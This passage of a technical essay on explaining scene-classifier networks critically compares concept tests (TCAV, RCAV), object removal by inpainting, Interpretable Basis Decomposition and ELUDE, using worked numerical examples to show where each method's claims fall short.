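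The comparison with random directions also differs. Pfau and colleagues shuffle the labels of the attribute images, train a direction on them and compute its score, and repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of these random directions whose score is at least as far from zero as the real direction's score. For example, 10 such directions out of 500 give a p-value of 0.02.

They tried both methods on pairs that ought to be unrelated, such as textures for the class "great white shark" and colours for "apron". TCAV reported a significant effect every time. RCAV reported none after correcting for the number of tests. Most of the improvement came from the shuffling. Before that correction, RCAV's false-positive rate on the shark textures was 13% with shuffled labels and 93% with a t-test. The scores of meaningless directions do not follow a bell curve, and the t-test underestimates their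 spread. Nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture in sharks, but a test that is positive for every pair can't distinguish used attributes from unused ones.

The step itself also seems to help. Pfau and colleagues changed the contrast of tissue images by 3% and recorded how much each prediction moved. In TCAV's worst layer, RCAV put pairs of images in the right order of sensitivity 92% of the time, against 45% for TCAV, which is no better than guessing. In three other layers, RCAV got 83% to 91% of pairs right, against 68% to 70% for TCAV.

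These experiments used classifiers of objects, clothes and medical images, so they give no direct evidence about scene classifiers. Both methods also depend on finding the right direction for an attribute. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that a direction that detects an attribute well can still give arbitrary TCAV scores. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studies how the direction varies with the random images used to train it. Because of this variation, the most recent reformulation, *α-TCAV* (2026), treats the direction as a random quantity. A step along a "bed" direction may also lead to activations that no photograph would produce.

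### Taking objects out of photographs

Editing the photograph avoids the question of whether a direction or a unit represents beds. The ideal comparison is between two photographs that are identical except that one contains the object. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, made such pairs by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of ten kinds of scene. They trained networks on the edited photographs, and could then remove an object by going back to the original.

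When every object appeared equally often in every scene, a scene classifier did slightly better without the objects (95.5%) than with them (94.0%). When a dog was instead pasted into all the training photographs of bamboo forests and none of the other nine classes, accuracy on bamboo forests was 97% with the dog and 78% without it. Removing the dog still lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when it appeared in up to six of the ten classes, but the drop disappeared when it appeared in seven or more. The classifier had learned to use the dog where it helped identify the scene.

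An ordinary photograph has no original version without the bed, so removing the bed leaves a hole that has to be filled, and the filling can also affect the prediction. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) describe a classifier that assigned a probability of 0.83 to "freight car" for a photograph of one. When they greyed out parts of the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. This drop doesn't show that the network recognizes freight cars almost entirely by their surroundings, because its training images had no such grey patches and its prediction for an image with them may mean very little.

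A crude filling can also leave too much of the object in the image. Agarwal and Nguyen filled in the birds in 1,000 photographs and tested whether a classifier could still identify the species. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the originals. It was still right for 26.4% of the photographs when they blurred the bird and 13.3% when they greyed it out, probably because the outline remained visible. Inpainting, in which a generative model paints a plausible background into the hole, reduced accuracy to 8.9%. Random noise reduced it to 4.4%, but the resulting images look nothing like photographs.

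Blur has the same weakness when researchers use it to remove an object's surroundings. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026), a study of image search, two strong networks kept 76.2% and 72.2% of their accuracy when the background was blurred. They kept only 62.8% and 55.2% when the researchers instead shuffled the background's pixels, which preserves its colours but destroys its layout, so the networks had still been using information from the blurred scene.

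Inpainting has therefore become the usual choice. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) used it to remove objects from COCO and ADE20K photographs, and the predictions about what else was in the picture changed significantly. *What Do They See?* (2026) removed every object in a set of driving scenes, one at a time. The paper argues that a realistic edit changes only the missing object, so a changed output is caused by the object's absence and not by a strange-looking patch.

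That argument holds only if the edit is clean, and other studies from 2026 check whether it is. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) discarded edits that left traces of the removed object, such as the red glare of a vehicle's taillights. An inpainting model also fills the hole with whatever it has learned to expect there, which in a bedroom could be another piece of furniture. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) therefore made all 1,306 of its edited scenes a second time with a different kind of inpainting model.

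Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured how much the editing itself affects a model's answers. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by erasing an object and asking whether it was there. They then subtracted the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture from the error rate for the erased object, so that general damage from the edit cancels out. On two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. None of the 2026 studies tests a Places365 classifier, but anyone testing one by erasing beds from pictures of bedrooms would need the same controls.

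### Repeated and correlated evidence

Even a perfect edit can fail to show that a network uses an object. In the made-up bedroom photograph from the first section, the bed unit contributed 6 to the bedroom score, the warm-light unit contributed 4, and the ski resort score was 0. Switching off the bed unit leaves 4 against 0, so the network still predicts "bedroom". Its probability, if computed in the usual way from the two scores, falls only from 99.995% to 98.2%. Switching off only the warm-light unit lowers it even less. Either unit is enough to keep the prediction at "bedroom", so removing one at a time doesn't reveal that the network uses both unless the scores themselves are recorded.

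Scenes contain many such backups. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, studied an extreme case, aerial photographs in which a single kind of land can fill most of the frame. One network was 90% confident that a photograph showed farmland. When they covered part of the field with a black rectangle, the network's confidence rose to 99%. When most of the picture was black, its confidence was still 38%.

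Researchers use deletion to grade explanations. A deletion test removes the regions that a heatmap marks as important, starting with the most important, and rates the heatmap highly if the classifier's confidence drops fast. In one farmland photograph, confidence was 0.98 after the most relevant tenth of the pixels was removed and 0.64 after half were removed. A heatmap that correctly marked the whole field would get a poor grade, because every remaining piece of field supports the same answer. A heatmap for a class that occupies one small corner gets a good grade because the evidence is lost as soon as that corner is removed.

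Klotz and colleagues found that the test is more reliable when it removes the least relevant regions first and fills them with an average value. On satellite images, this version scored 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that small disturbances affect the test's results little and large ones affect them strongly. Three versions that started with the most relevant regions scored between 0.58 and 0.64. Klotz and colleagues expect less trouble with ordinary photographs, where the evidence often sits in one distinctive object. That seems right for a photograph of a bedroom with one bed, but a photograph of a corn field or a forest is much more like a satellite image of farmland.

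Correlated objects cause a different difficulty, since beds come with pillows, lamps and bedside tables. If an edit removes the bed and the pillows on it, both contribute to the drop in the scene's score. If the bedside table stays, a network can still predict "bedroom" from it. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), two models named the scene correctly for 96.2% and 97.0% of complete photographs. From a single object, they often identified the general kind of place, such as indoors or outdoors, but less often the exact scene. Several objects thus each provide part of the evidence for a scene, and the effect of removing one depends on which others remain.

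An object's influence spreads beyond its location as the image passes through the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared pairs of images with and without a cue, such as the water behind a bird or an object beside a car. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without it, then ran the rest of the network and measured what share of the cue's effect on the class score this undid. The replacement undid most of the effect in early layers but little in later ones, because by then the cue had altered activations elsewhere.

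Their networks classified birds and cars, but convolutional scene classifiers mix neighbouring locations in the same way. In the last feature map of a ResNet18, some of a bed's contribution to the bedroom score may come from locations over the wall or the floor. A heatmap drawn from that layer shows where the contributions are, but the object that caused them may be somewhere else.

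## Splitting a class's weights into attribute directions

Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2018, rewrites the 512 weights that a ResNet18 uses for "bedroom" as a sum of attribute directions plus a residual. This also splits any photograph's bedroom score into a contribution from each attribute and one from the residual. Switching off units or erasing objects can show that a bedroom prediction depends on beds, but neither method itemizes the score.

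### Learning 660 attribute directions

The first stage learns one direction per attribute from Broden. Zhou and colleagues used only objects and parts and dropped those with fewer than ten images, which left 660 attributes and about 30,000 images. They shrank the outlines to the size of the feature map to give each location its own attribute labels. In a ResNet18, each location corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but its labels come from a single pixel, so a small object can be missing from the labels.

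For each attribute $c$, they then trained a logistic classifier. It reads the feature values $x_p$ at one location and outputs the probability that the attribute is there:

$$P(c \text{ at } p) = \sigma(v_c^\top x_p + b_c)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A location can show both a bed and a pillow, so the team trained the 660 classifiers independently.

Most locations show no lamp, so a classifier that always answered "no lamp" would usually be right. The team therefore fixed the training mix at 20 negative examples for every positive one. They also ran five rounds of hard negative mining, which finds the negative examples the classifier gets most wrong and trains on them. For "bed", these are more likely to be sofas than patches of sky, so the direction has to distinguish beds from similar things, not just furniture from the outdoors.

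The classifiers were more accurate on the features of stronger networks. Their mean average precision was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG16, 0.784 for ResNet18 and 0.804 for ResNet50, where 1 would mean that every location with an attribute ranks above every location without it. These are averages over all the attributes, and later work found many individual attributes hard to learn.

In the last step of this stage, Zhou and colleagues normalize $v_c$ by subtracting the mean from its weights and scaling the result to length 1. The length of $v_c$ depends on the details of training, and a direction twice as long would need only half the coefficient to have the same effect. The resulting direction, $q_c$, has no threshold, so it can contribute to a score even where the classifier would have predicted that the attribute was absent.

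The published code, CSAILVision's *IBD*, includes trained directions for a Places365 ResNet18 and a script for retraining them. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran this code for *Overlooked Factors*.

### Choosing attributes for a class

The second stage looks for a short list of attributes that approximates the class weight vector:

$$w_k = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + \dots + s_n q_n + r$$

The coefficients $s_i$ say how much of each direction to use, and $r$ is the residual. IBD builds the list greedily. It tries each of the 660 attributes alone and keeps the one that leaves the shortest residual. It then tries adding each of the others, recalculating all the coefficients every time, and again keeps the best. If the columns of $C$ are the directions chosen so far, each step solves

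$$\min_{c}\ \min_{s \ge 0}\ \lVert w_k - [C \mid q_c]\,s \rVert$$

where $[C \mid q_c]$ is $C$ with the candidate direction added as another column.

The coefficients cannot be negative because Zhou and colleagues consider negated attributes harder to understand. "A bedroom has a bed and a pillow" is a more natural explanation than "a bedroom has a bed and lacks a stove". They also want few attributes so that the explanation is easier to understand.

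A made-up network has three units and a bedroom vector $w = (3, 1, 2)$. The labelled attributes are bed, with direction $q_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, and pillow, with direction $q_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Neither direction involves the third unit.

Alone, the bed direction gets a coefficient of 3 and leaves the residual (0, 1, 2), with length 2.24. The pillow direction gets 2.6 and leaves a residual of length 2.69. The greedy step therefore picks bed. When pillow joins, an exact fit to the first two units requires

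$$s_1 + 0.6\,s_2 = 3, \qquad 0.8\,s_2 = 1$$

so $s_2 = 1.25$ and $s_1 = 2.25$. The bed coefficient falls from 3 to 2.25 because the pillow direction points partly the same way and takes over some of the bed's share. The residual is now (0, 0, 2).

If the bedroom vector were $(3, -1, 2)$, activity in the second unit would count against "bedroom", and the same fit would need a pillow coefficient of −1.25. The method forbids negative coefficients, so pillow gets zero, bed keeps its 3, and the residual is $(0, -1, 2)$. The residual then includes negative evidence that a labelled direction could have described, along with whatever has no label. A large residual can therefore result from the ban on negative coefficients as well as from missing labels. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues allow negative weights so that attributes can account for more of the model.

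### From the class vector to one photograph

Once the class vector is split, the score of a photograph with feature vector $a$ splits in the same way:

$$h_k(a) = s_1 q_1^\top a + \dots + s_n q_n^\top a + r^\top a + b_k$$

Suppose we use the original bedroom vector, (3, 1, 2), to score a photograph with $a = (2, 1, 1)$, and the bias is zero. The score is 6 + 1 + 2 = 9. The bed contributes 2.25 × 2 = 4.5. The pillow direction's dot product with $a$ is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the pillow contributes 1.25 × 2 = 2.5. The residual contributes the remaining 2.

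The residual is thus 22% of the score, but its length of 2 is 53% of the class vector's length of 3.74. Measured by squared length, as in the first section's example, it is 4 out of 14, or 29%.

The split also produces a heatmap for each attribute, because averaging over locations can come after the multiplication. Suppose the photograph has only two locations, with feature values (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), which average to (2, 1, 1).

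| Part of the score | Location 1 | Location 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Pillow | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Residual | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Whole score | 13 | 5 | 9 |

The first row is the heatmap for "bed" and the third is the heatmap for the residual. The last row is the class activation map, the single heatmap that an earlier method would produce for the whole class. That map shows that location 1 matters most, and IBD also shows that the bed direction accounts for most of that location's value of 13.

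AlexNet and VGG16 have other layers between the last feature map and the score, so they have no single class weight vector to split. To compare classes across networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with averaging and retrained. To explain individual photographs, they instead followed Grad-CAM, which builds its heatmap from the average gradient of the class score, and decomposed this gradient as if it were the class weight vector. The gradient changes from one photograph to the next, so the list of attributes does too. The parts add up to the Grad-CAM heatmap but generally not to the class score.

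In the paper's main illustration, a network classifies a photograph as a living room. The wall contributes 24.8%, the sofa 9.3% and the table 6.25%, and the residual is 40.2%. Other attributes, not shown, contribute the remaining 19%. In a second example, a topiary garden, the residual is 45.97%. The seven listed attributes, led by hedge at 20.99%, make up the rest almost exactly, so this decomposition seems to use only about seven of the 660 available directions.

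### How large the residual is

Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9% for ResNet50 across scene classes. They conclude that IBD's labelled attributes leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained.

The *ELUDE* footnote mentioned in the first section reverses the meaning of this number. It gives 65.9% as the share that IBD is "able to explain", but the original paper gives it as the share left unexplained. The footnote is meant to show that *ELUDE*'s own percentages are not low for this kind of work. Correcting it would make the comparison more favourable to *ELUDE*, though the two percentages would still measure different things.

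The share that IBD's attributes explain for ResNet50 could be about a third or more than half, because the paper does not say which quantity it averaged to get the 65.9% residual. If the 65.9% is a share of scores, IBD explains the remaining 34.1%, and the footnote should be corrected to that figure. But the paper introduces the 65.9% as the "magnitude of the residual", which sounds more like the length of a vector. The squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add up to the squared length of their sum, but the lengths themselves do not add up this way. In the worked example, the attributes' part of the class vector, (3, 1, 0), has 85% of the full length, while the residual has 53%. If ResNet50's residual has 65.9% of the length, it has about 43% of the squared length, and the attributes have the other 57%.

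The two illustrated photographs have residuals of 40.2% and 45.97%, both below the mean, but the authors may have picked them as clear examples, so they do not settle the question. A residual can also make up a smaller share of a score than of a class vector, as it does in the worked example, partly because positive and negative evidence inside it can cancel. With the vector $(3, -1, 2)$, the residual has 60% of the length, but it contributes only −1 + 2 = 1 to a score of 7, or 14%.

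The size of the residual also depends on the width of the layer. A ResNet50's feature vector has 2,048 entries, so even all 660 directions cannot cover most of that space. A ResNet18's feature vector has only 512 entries, so 660 directions could reproduce nearly any class vector if IBD used them all and allowed negative coefficients. A large residual in a ResNet18 would therefore mostly result from IBD using only a few directions and no negative coefficients, and the mean residual for ResNet50 doesn't apply to it.

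Zhou and colleagues note two limits of IBD. First, it can name only attributes in its dictionary, and they offer the mean residual as a measure of how much this matters. Second, the residual might not shrink to zero even with a vast dictionary, because a network may use visual features that match no human concept. They suggest that describing those features may take new methods.

The paper does not discuss the converse of the second limit, which is that a small residual would not show that the attributes are the right ones. Any 512 independent directions, including random ones, can reproduce a ResNet18's class vectors exactly if negative coefficients are allowed. A small residual supports the chosen attributes only when the list is short and there is separate evidence that each direction stands for its label.

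### An exact sum can still be unfaithful

The paper describes each explanation, a vector decomposition, as "faithful to the network". This is true in the sense that the contributions, the residual and the bias add up exactly to the class score. But they would do so for any directions, since the residual is defined as whatever remains. The exact sum therefore doesn't show whether the network uses beds in the way the explanation suggests.

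One problem is that an attribute's contribution depends on which other attributes have been labelled, even when the network and the photograph stay the same. In the worked example, "bed" would contribute 6 to the score of 9 if it were the only attribute in the dictionary, but it contributes 4.5 when "pillow" is included too. "Pillow" alone would have a coefficient of 2.6 and contribute 5.2, compared with 2.5 alongside "bed".

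The fitting procedure also affects which attributes appear important. *ELUDE* compares IBD with its own method by listing each one's six most important attributes for each of six randomly chosen scenes, using the same 660 attributes. Only eight of IBD's 36 entries also appear in *ELUDE*'s list for the same scene, and none do for embassies, although Ramaswamy and colleagues write that the important attributes tend to agree. Part of the difference is deliberate, because *ELUDE* also lists attributes that count against a scene and its fitting method favours common attributes. Even so, readers might form quite different ideas of what the network looks for depending on which list they saw.

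This dependence on the dictionary would be weaker if attribute directions did not overlap. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) retrained IBD's directions and measured the angle between every pair. For a ResNet18 trained on Places365, the angles averaged 85.7° and ranged from 45.5° to 99.5°. For a VGG16 trained on objects, they averaged 88.2° and ranged from 57.7° to 100°. Doumanoglou and colleagues consider both sets approximately orthogonal.

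That is a fair description of a typical pair, such as bed and crosswalk. But the attributes used to explain "bedroom" occur together in bedrooms, so their directions are more likely to be among the close pairs. The bed and pillow directions in the worked example are 53° apart, which is within the range measured for ResNet18. For a photograph with the feature vector (2, 0, 0), where only the "bed" unit is active, the pillow direction would still contribute 1.5 to a score of 6.

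Greedy selection avoids some of this double counting. If two directions are nearly parallel and IBD has chosen one, the other adds little to the fit and may never enter the list. But the chosen attribute then gets all the credit for what the two share.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also point out that IBD allows only one direction per attribute. A network might represent a double bed and a steel bunk in two different directions. A single "bed" direction would miss part of how the network represents beds, and that part would end up in the residual. Some of the residual may therefore come from attributes that do have labels.

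A subtler problem is that the best direction for detecting an attribute can differ from the direction in which the attribute changes the features. Suppose a layer has two units, a bed raises only the first, and bright light raises both equally. If the amounts of bed and light are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the feature vector is $(\alpha + \beta,\ \beta)$. The best bed detector subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the light and leaves $\alpha$. Its direction is (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) at length 1, while a bed changes the features in the direction (1, 0).

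A class with the weight vector (0, −1), perhaps a dim place such as a wine cellar, has a score of $-\beta$, so beds don't affect it. IBD still gives "bed" a positive coefficient of 0.71, because the class vector and the bed detector both have a negative weight on the second unit. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the bed contributes +1 and the residual −2, for a score of −1. Doubling the amount of bed changes these to +2 and −3, and the score is still −1. The two terms add up exactly to the score both times, but the bed's contribution is an artefact that the residual cancels.

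Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) therefore give each attribute two directions. The decoding direction detects the attribute, and the encoding direction is the direction in which the attribute changes the features. An attribute's contribution to the class score is the amount detected times the dot product of its encoding direction with the class vector. In the wine cellar example, the bed's encoding direction is (1, 0) and the class vector is (0, −1). Their dot product is zero, so the bed correctly contributes nothing.

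The pair of directions solves the problem of the light but not that of correlated objects. The encoding direction has to be estimated from data, and the paper does this using how the features vary together with the detector's output. This method assumes that everything unrelated to the attribute varies independently of it, which is often false in photographs of rooms. Pillows tend to appear where beds do, so an estimated "bed" direction may include some of the effect of pillows.

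Many later methods split the feature vectors instead of the class weights. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (July 2026), which explains a frozen network as IBD does, describes the common approach as non-negative matrix factorization, which usually means taking the feature vectors of many images from a single class and approximating each as a non-negative sum of a few learned directions. These directions describe what the images have in common, but the class weights may not use them, whereas IBD starts from the weights.

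Even a correct contribution to a score may play no part in the decision, because anything that adds equally to two scores cannot help the classifier choose between them. Suppose the made-up network also has a class "hotel room" with the weight vector (2, 1, 2). For the same photograph its score is 7, of which the bed contributes 2.5, the pillow 2.5 and the residual 2. The pillow and the residual contribute the same amounts to "bedroom", where they make up half of the score. Only the bed decides between the two classes, because it contributes 4.5 to "bedroom" and 2.5 to "hotel room". Likewise, the wall's 24.8% of a living room score may do little to distinguish living rooms from bedrooms or offices, which also have walls, but much more to distinguish them from beaches.

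A more direct test of IBD would remove the residual from every class vector, leaving only the attribute part, and count how many predictions stay the same. Zhou and colleagues report no such test, and they did not remove objects from the photographs to see whether scores fell by the contributions given in the explanations. They asked people which explanations seemed more reasonable, but people cannot tell from an explanation whether the network would have behaved differently without a sofa in the photograph.

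The residual is also hard to study. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues object that it is high-dimensional. Each of the 365 classes has its own residual vector, and the method does not require related classes, such as bedroom and living room, to have similar ones. Understanding what the residuals contain might therefore mean examining hundreds of different directions.

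## Reproducing predictions from attributes and a few unlabelled features

ELUDE (Explanation via Labelled and Unlabelled DEcomposition) collects whatever the attributes miss in a few directions that all classes share, rather than in a separate residual for each class. Ramaswamy and colleagues also fit a surrogate to the network's predictions instead of splitting its weights as IBD does.

### Two fits in sequence

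ELUDE describes each probe photograph with a list $z$ of zeros and ones, which records the attributes people labelled in it, and the feature vector $a$. The surrogate's target is $\hat y$, the class the network predicted, whether or not that prediction was correct.

The first fit uses only the labels. Over all photographs $i$, it solves

$$\min_{W}\ \sum_i \text{CE}(\hat y_i,\ W^\top z_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1$$

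The cross-entropy, CE, is small when the surrogate gives a high probability to the network's class. The second term is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights in $W$. This penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so the explanation uses few attributes.

The second fit keeps $W$ fixed and adds the network's features:

$$\min_{U,V}\ \sum_i \text{CE}(\hat y_i,\ W^\top z_i + V^\top U a_i)$$

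The matrix $U$ turns the 512 entries of $a$ into $r$ unlabelled features, and $V$ holds each class's weights for them. If the rank $r$ is low, someone who wants to understand the rest of the network has only a few features to look at.

Fitting both parts at the same time would be pointless, because the fit could ignore the attributes and copy the network's last layer, which already computes its answers from $a$. Fitting the attributes first credits them with everything that the labels and the features could both explain. Suppose "bed" alone reproduces the network's answer on 90 of 100 photographs, an unlabelled feature for warm light alone reproduces it on 95, and the two together reproduce it on 98. In ELUDE's order, the attribute explains 90% and the feature adds 8 points. In the opposite order, the feature explains 95% and the attribute adds 3 points. The network is the same in both cases,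 so the 90% doesn't show how much it relies on beds.

Fitting the attributes first protects their share of the explanation, but the unlabelled features can still contain information about them. The labels record only whether an attribute is present, so a sliver of sky counts as much as a sky that fills the frame. The feature vector can encode the amount of sky, and the second fit can use it. The penalty also shrinks the weights that remain nonzero in the first fit. If "bed" gets too small a weight, the second fit can compensate with a direction in $a$ that responds to beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe their unlabelled subspace as uncorrelated with the attributes, but the second objective doesn't enforce this.

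### Six attributes for indoors and outdoors

For their main experiments, Ramaswamy and colleagues randomly split the ADE20K photographs into 11,839 for training, 3,947 for choosing settings and 3,947 for testing. They kept the 112 objects and parts that appear in at least 150 of the training photographs.

Before fitting any attributes, they measured how well a surrogate could do with full access to the features. They trained an unrestricted linear layer on $a$, using the ADE20K photographs, to predict the network's answers. It reproduced 97.7% of the network's choices between indoors and outdoors, and they treat this figure as a ceiling.

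Attributes alone reached 95.7%, with only six non-zero weights.

| Counts towards | Attributes and their weights |
|---|---|
| Outdoors | sky (+2.14), tree (+1.44), building (+0.87) |
| Indoors | floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32), ceiling (−0.61) |

Without the constant term, a street with sky, trees and buildings scores 4.45, and a room with a floor, walls and a ceiling scores −3.52. If the room has a window and the annotator also outlined the sky and a tree behind the glass, the score is 0.06, almost a tie. The network might still classify such a photograph correctly, since it can distinguish a patch of sky in a window from a whole sky. Such rooms may account for some of the surrogate's mistakes.

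### Sixteen categories

With the 16 broader categories as possible answers, a surrogate that used 29 of the 112 attributes reproduced 46.2% of the network's predictions, against a ceiling of 78.0%. Adding four unlabelled features raised the share reproduced to over 70%, and adding eight raised it to over 75%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the low ceiling to the difficulty of explaining a complex network, and more generally to the use of probe images from another dataset. The grouping of scenes probably contributes too. If the network's category is the one containing its top-scoring scene, each category's score is the highest of its scenes' scores, and a maximum of linear functions is usually not linear. Suppose category A contains two scenes, with scores $t$ and $-t$, and category B contains one scene, with a constant score of 0.5. The network chooses A when $t$ is above 0.5 or below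 −0.5, which a linear rule with one cut-off on $t$ can't reproduce. This problem doesn't arise when all 365 scenes are possible answers, because the network's own last layer is linear and would match its predictions perfectly.

The 78.0% is also not a strict upper limit, because the attribute labels come from people and can contain information that a linear layer doesn't extract from the feature vector.

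The attributes alone reproduced 46.2% of the network's predictions on average, but this share varied widely between categories. The table gives the share for each category, along with the attributes that have the largest weights, positive or negative.

| Category | Most important attributes | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Home and hotel | bed, sky, sink, person, tree | 99.0% |
| Commercial buildings and towns | building, skyscraper, wall, floor, sidewalk | 93.5% |
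| Water, ice and snow | wall, building, floor, mountain, road | 60.6% |
| Forest, field and jungle | wall, floor, building, tree, road | 40.2% |
| Workplace | sky, tree, bed, building | 14.2% |
| Shopping and dining | sky, shelf, person, tree, windowpane | 12.4% |
| Cultural and historical | floor, building, car, ceiling, grass | 6.5% |
| Cabins, gardens and farms | floor, tree, plant, house, ceiling | 4.7% |
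| Outdoor transport | floor, wall, car, road, building | 3.2% |
| The other seven categories | mostly sky, tree, floor and wall | 0.0% |

A surrogate can get 99.0% of one category right by predicting it too often. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that part of the pattern arises because ADE20K is imbalanced, with many photographs of homes and hotels. When a surrogate can't distinguish between categories for an indoor photograph, predicting "home and hotel" gives it the best chance of being right. It is hard to tell how much of the 46.2% comes from the attributes without knowing what share of predictions a surrogate would reproduce by always predicting "home and hotel".

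The penalty makes the imbalance worse. At the setting the team chose in scikit-learn, a software library, fitting minimises a total in which each unit of weight adds 1 and each photograph's loss is multiplied by 0.01. A small increase in a weight reduces a photograph's loss by at most the size of the increase. A positive weight can therefore lower the total only if the attribute appears in more than 100 of the training photographs that the network put in that category. A rarer attribute can't count in the category's favour, however well it identifies the category. The only non-zero weight for indoor sports and leisure is a negative one for sky, so the explanation uses the absence of sky to recognise a gym and none of the features that make it a gym.

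Missing labels are only one reason for the zeros. "Mountain" is among the labelled attributes and has a non-zero weight for the category of mountains, desert and sky, yet the surrogate never reproduced a prediction of that category. A better-balanced set of photographs, or a weaker penalty for rare categories, might raise the attributes' share without new labels.

### All 365 scenes

For the full classifier, Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same 660 Broden attributes as IBD. The surrogate reproduced over 65% of predictions with 32 unlabelled features and over 70% with 64.

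The attributes alone again did well on a few familiar places, reproducing more than 80% of the network's predictions for eight scenes: home office, bedroom, kitchen, dining room, bathroom, highway, street and skyscraper. The network predicted each of 121 scenes more than 25 times on ADE20K. For 46 of these, including arcades, berths and hotel exteriors, the attributes never reproduced the network's prediction. General attributes such as sky, floor, building, tree and person were often among the ten most important for a scene, much as with 16 categories.

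Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that attributes explain less of a model as the model becomes more complex, but all three tests used the same ResNet18 and changed only the number of possible answers. Random guessing between two equally common answers matches about half of the predictions, while guessing among 365 matches almost none. Finer classes also leave fewer photographs for learning each class. The attributes' share therefore falls partly because of these effects and partly because labels are missing for the things that distinguish, say, an arcade from a bowling alley.

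The surrogate's linearity could also explain part of the gap. A linear model can add evidence from a bed and a stove, but it can't represent a type of scene that contains one or the other but never both. The second fit can capture this combination if the network's features encode it. ELUDE then counts the combination as unlabelled, even though people labelled both objects.

### What the unlabelled features respond to

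To find out what the unlabelled features in the 16-category explanation represented, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the photographs with the highest and lowest values of each one. With one or two features, the photographs had no obvious theme. With four, photographs of castle-like buildings had the highest values of one feature, and photographs of people eating had the lowest values of another. With eight, some features seemed to correspond to shop windows or golf courses. If people labelled these things, the explanation could use them as attributes and would need fewer unlabelled features.

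They also looked at the photographs in which the unlabelled features contributed most, in total, to each category. For shopping and dining, these showed shop windows, which could be a missing attribute. For indoor cultural places, they showed galleries, which are one of the scenes in that category. A feature that detects galleries partly restates the category and doesn't show what in the photograph led to the prediction.

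The individual features are also less definite than they appear from this inspection. If the fit produces features $u_1$ and $u_2$, we could replace them with $u_1 + u_2$ and $u_1 - u_2$, change the class weights in $V$ to match, and get identical predictions from the surrogate. Yet the photographs with the highest value of $u_1 + u_2$ could look quite different from those with the highest value of $u_1$. Training therefore determines the space that the features span, but a feature for castles may not reappear when someone repeats the fit. Random rotations of a layer's units raised a similar issue for network dissection, but there the network's own units provided a natural set of axes, which ELUDE's features lack.

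The team also drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for the network and for the unlabelled part of the explanation. The network's heatmaps tended to cover the main objects, such as the bed in a bedroom, while those of the unlabelled part often covered the edges of the picture. To check this impression, the team kept the top quarter of each heatmap and calculated its intersection over union with the outlines of the 29 attributes that the surrogate used. The average was 8.8% for the network and 6.5% for the unlabelled part, and the network's heatmap overlapped more for 21 of the 29 objects.

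The difference is in the expected direction but small. The exceptions were mostly background, such as wall, sky, floor and ceiling. These are among the attributes that the first fit used most, so the unlabelled part would gain little from those regions if the labels had captured everything useful about them. It may be using information that a yes-or-no label leaves out, such as how much sky is visible or what kind of floor a room has.

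### How few is eight?

To choose the number of unlabelled features, Ramaswamy and colleagues start from $r_{\text{all}}$, the smallest number of features that can mimic the network without any attributes. They subtract $r_A$, the number of attributes with non-zero weights, and pick a nearby power of two. For the 16 categories, they report $r_{\text{all}} = 32$ and $r_A = 29$, a difference of 3. The explanation needed 8 features, and they suggest this is because the 29 attributes did not cover all 16 categories.

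However, 32 can't be the true minimum. The unlabelled part produces 16 scores from the 512 entries of $a$, so $V^\top U$ has 16 rows and therefore a rank of at most 16. This means that 16 features can contribute exactly the same to the scores as any 32. In fact, 15 are always enough, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which category wins. A fit with 32 features may have done better because redundant features made training easier, or by chance.

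With the correct maximum, the rule gives a negative number, since 15 − 29 = −14. The subtraction assumes that each attribute saves one feature, but many attributes can contribute to the same difference between scores. The clearest example is the indoor/outdoor surrogate, whose six attributes all contribute to the single difference between the outdoor and indoor scores. One unlabelled feature could supply that difference just as well, and the linear layer that set the ceiling of 97.7% amounts to one unlabelled feature and no attributes.

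The fair comparison for eight features is therefore with the 15 or 16 that can exactly reproduce any linear classifier with 16 answers, rather than with the 512 entries of the feature vector. The explanation uses about half as many. For 365 scenes, exact reproduction needs at most 364 features, so 32 or 64 is a much greater reduction, but it also leaves nearly a third of the predictions unexplained.

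It would be more useful to compare eight features with the attributes to eight features without them. The full explanation reproduces 75% of the predictions. If eight features alone reproduced, say, 74%, the attributes would add almost nothing, whereas if they reproduced 50%, the attributes would add 25 percentage points.

### Transfer to other classifiers

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether the same unlabelled features could help explain other classifiers that use the same feature vector. They split the last layer of the ResNet18 into one classifier per category, each of which predicts a scene within its category. Two of these classifiers each predicted a single scene for almost every ADE20K photograph, so the team dropped them and kept the other 14.

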